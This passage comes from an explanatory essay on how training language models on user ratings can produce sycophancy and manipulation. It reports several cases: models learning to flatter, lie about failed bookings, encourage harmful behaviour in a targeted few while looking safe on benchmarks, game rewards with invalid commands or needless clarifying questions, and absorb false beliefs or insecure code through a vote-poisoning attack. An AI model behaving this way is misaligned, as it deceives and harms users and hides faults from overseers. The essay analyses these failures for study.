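A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could tip the balance. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a frank one, while the ratings signal scores it 3 points above. If the ratings have a weight w and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

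−2(1 − w) + 3w = 5w − 2

Flattery lowers the score by half a point at a weight of 30% and raises it by half a point at 50%. Above 40%, training encourages flattery instead of discouraging it. A small advantage can change behaviour a lot, because training applies it repeatedly.

### One biased step or a loop

A feedback loop requires that flattering answers earn better ratings, that those ratings train a more flattering model, and that the new model's answers draw the ratings for another round. OpenAI's record supports the first step, since users liked the flattering version in the test, and it supports one round of training with a reward based on ratings. It does not show a second round. The update was in full use for only a few days, and neither account mentions a later model trained on the ratings it received.

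There may have been earlier rounds. The first account says OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, whereas the second says the April update introduced an additional signal based on that data. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The New York Times article, as printed in The Star (2025), dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Some flattery therefore probably predated the update, but it could have come from parts of the training other than users' ratings.

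OpenAI would have to publish how sycophantic each version was, which version's answers users rated, and how much weight those ratings had to settle the question. The published evidence fits one biased training step better. The A/B test then let the same bias influence which model everyone received.

Later data from another company also show that ratings can favour the wrong answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might, for instance, confirm a user's belief that they are being persecuted, or dictate messages for them to send to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same users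 would have rated a better answer.

Users' preference for disempowering answers does not automatically carry over to the next model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how good an answer is and supplies a reward in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The preference model therefore offered little protection against such answers, but it did not pass on the full bias in users' raw ratings.

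Another study of real chats, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), found through manual inspection that users tended to praise models for not refusing inappropriate requests. But refusal rates hardly differed between answers that drew praise and those that drew complaints.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the complete feedback loop with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its answers. Training then made the upvoted answers more likely and the downvoted ones less likely, and the updated model went on to the next round with the users.

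The four settings had about 128,000 opening situations in total. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and upvoted encouragement. In another, users asked for a booking, which failed without their seeing it, and they tended to downvote any mention of the error. The other two concerned political opinions and advice on risky choices.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and endorsed extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

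Repeated rounds probably matter because training can only reinforce answers the model already gives occasionally. Once the model gives mildly encouraging answers more often, more strongly encouraging ones turn up by chance in the next round and get upvotes. The experiment had no comparison model trained for equally long on ratings of the first model's answers, so it does not separate this effect from that of longer training.

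Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users easily influenced. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. It identified them from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

In the picture-selection example, hostile users had to exceed one in eight to win, because everybody received pictures from the same mixture. A chatbot can answer each person differently. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, and proper advice earns the reverse. Encouraging everybody scores −0.96 on average, and advising everybody properly scores +0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and advising everyone else properly scores +1, so the majority's votes no longer protect the 2% from being encouraged.

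The obvious remedies worked poorly:

- Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on safety benchmarks, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

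Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the scores did not differ from the original model's. These tests do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers chose the simulated users' tastes. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users have a good experience after making the harmful choice. The study shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how many real people would give such ratings.

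### Loops with live users

Some companies repeatedly retrain their models on data from live use. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model with rewards based on how users respond to the current version, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an undated article, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults the model learned this way.

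At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a correction, this would have sharply reduced how often it edited code. Engineers noticed both faults and changed the rewards. In A/B tests, the loop also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

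Meta's experience is longer and better documented. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in social chats. Meta deployed eight of them publicly between August 2024 and April 2025. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and users' behaviour was an additional signal. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement.

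Version 12 was the exception. A reward model built on user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one built on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In actual use, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two reward models' win rates as a warning and tries to keep them below 65%.

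Nie and colleagues also found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to favour flattery. They used such predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training set, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model's answers. In one test, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on, which brought back the old use of emojis.

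Faults such as excessive emojis or needless refusals faded within a few versions because staff tracked them and changed the data and the instructions to annotators. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but a fault that nobody measured could have persisted, especially if it increased engagement. Companies also have a reason to train on conversations with their newest model. Doing so, instead of using conversations with older models, increased Meta's engagement among active users by 10.6%.

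### Votes cast to deceive

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately corrupted ratings. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but cannot write them. The attacker asks the model to toss a coin and state a truth or a falsehood depending on the result, then upvotes only the falsehood.

With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, a small open model came to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. In multiple-choice questions, it chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5%, and 65% of the time if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the success rate from 34% to 73%. As with Souly and colleagues' planted documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

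The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually went back to denying that wags exist, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a security check, perhaps because the model had already learned to write code that way.

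Hillel and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned votes only once, so they did not test whether the error would grow in later rounds. Its growth would depend on how honest users voted. If they noticed a false answer and voted it down, their votes would counteract the error, making the loop gain negative. But few people would notice a missing security check, and some would upvote the code because it runs. Commercial services may also filter votes in ways the experiment did not.

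### What stopped the flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected the update because of evidence other than the signals that had favoured it. Human reviewers had raised concerns before the release, but OpenAI acted only after the update was widely used. The company says it watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. The public was also complaining. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the flattery a big story and had already heard from several journalists about it.

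OpenAI could then act quickly because it had kept the earlier model. It began restoring that model four days after the release started, without first having to find the cause or train a replacement. Some false road closures on Google Maps lasted about as long, even though a false closure is simpler to correct.

Going back to a saved version resets the current error in the formula for loop gain but leaves the bias b and the gain k unchanged, so the same training on the same ratings could produce the same fault again. According to The Decoder, the restored model was the March version, which also had problems with sycophancy.

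A fault can persist in training data after its source is withdrawn, as happened in a later, less harmful case at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI reinforced it by reusing model-written answers as training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Unlike the April update, this is a documented loop across several models, though the reward was designed by OpenAI and did not come from users' votes.

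After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let staff concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer for a rating would catch some errors. In the Claude data, ratings fell well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because those users did not know it was false.

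Complaints can also miss targeted flattery. The April update flattered everyone, including many people who disliked it. If a model flattered only the 2% who wanted it, as in the simulated therapy conversations, hardly anyone would complain.
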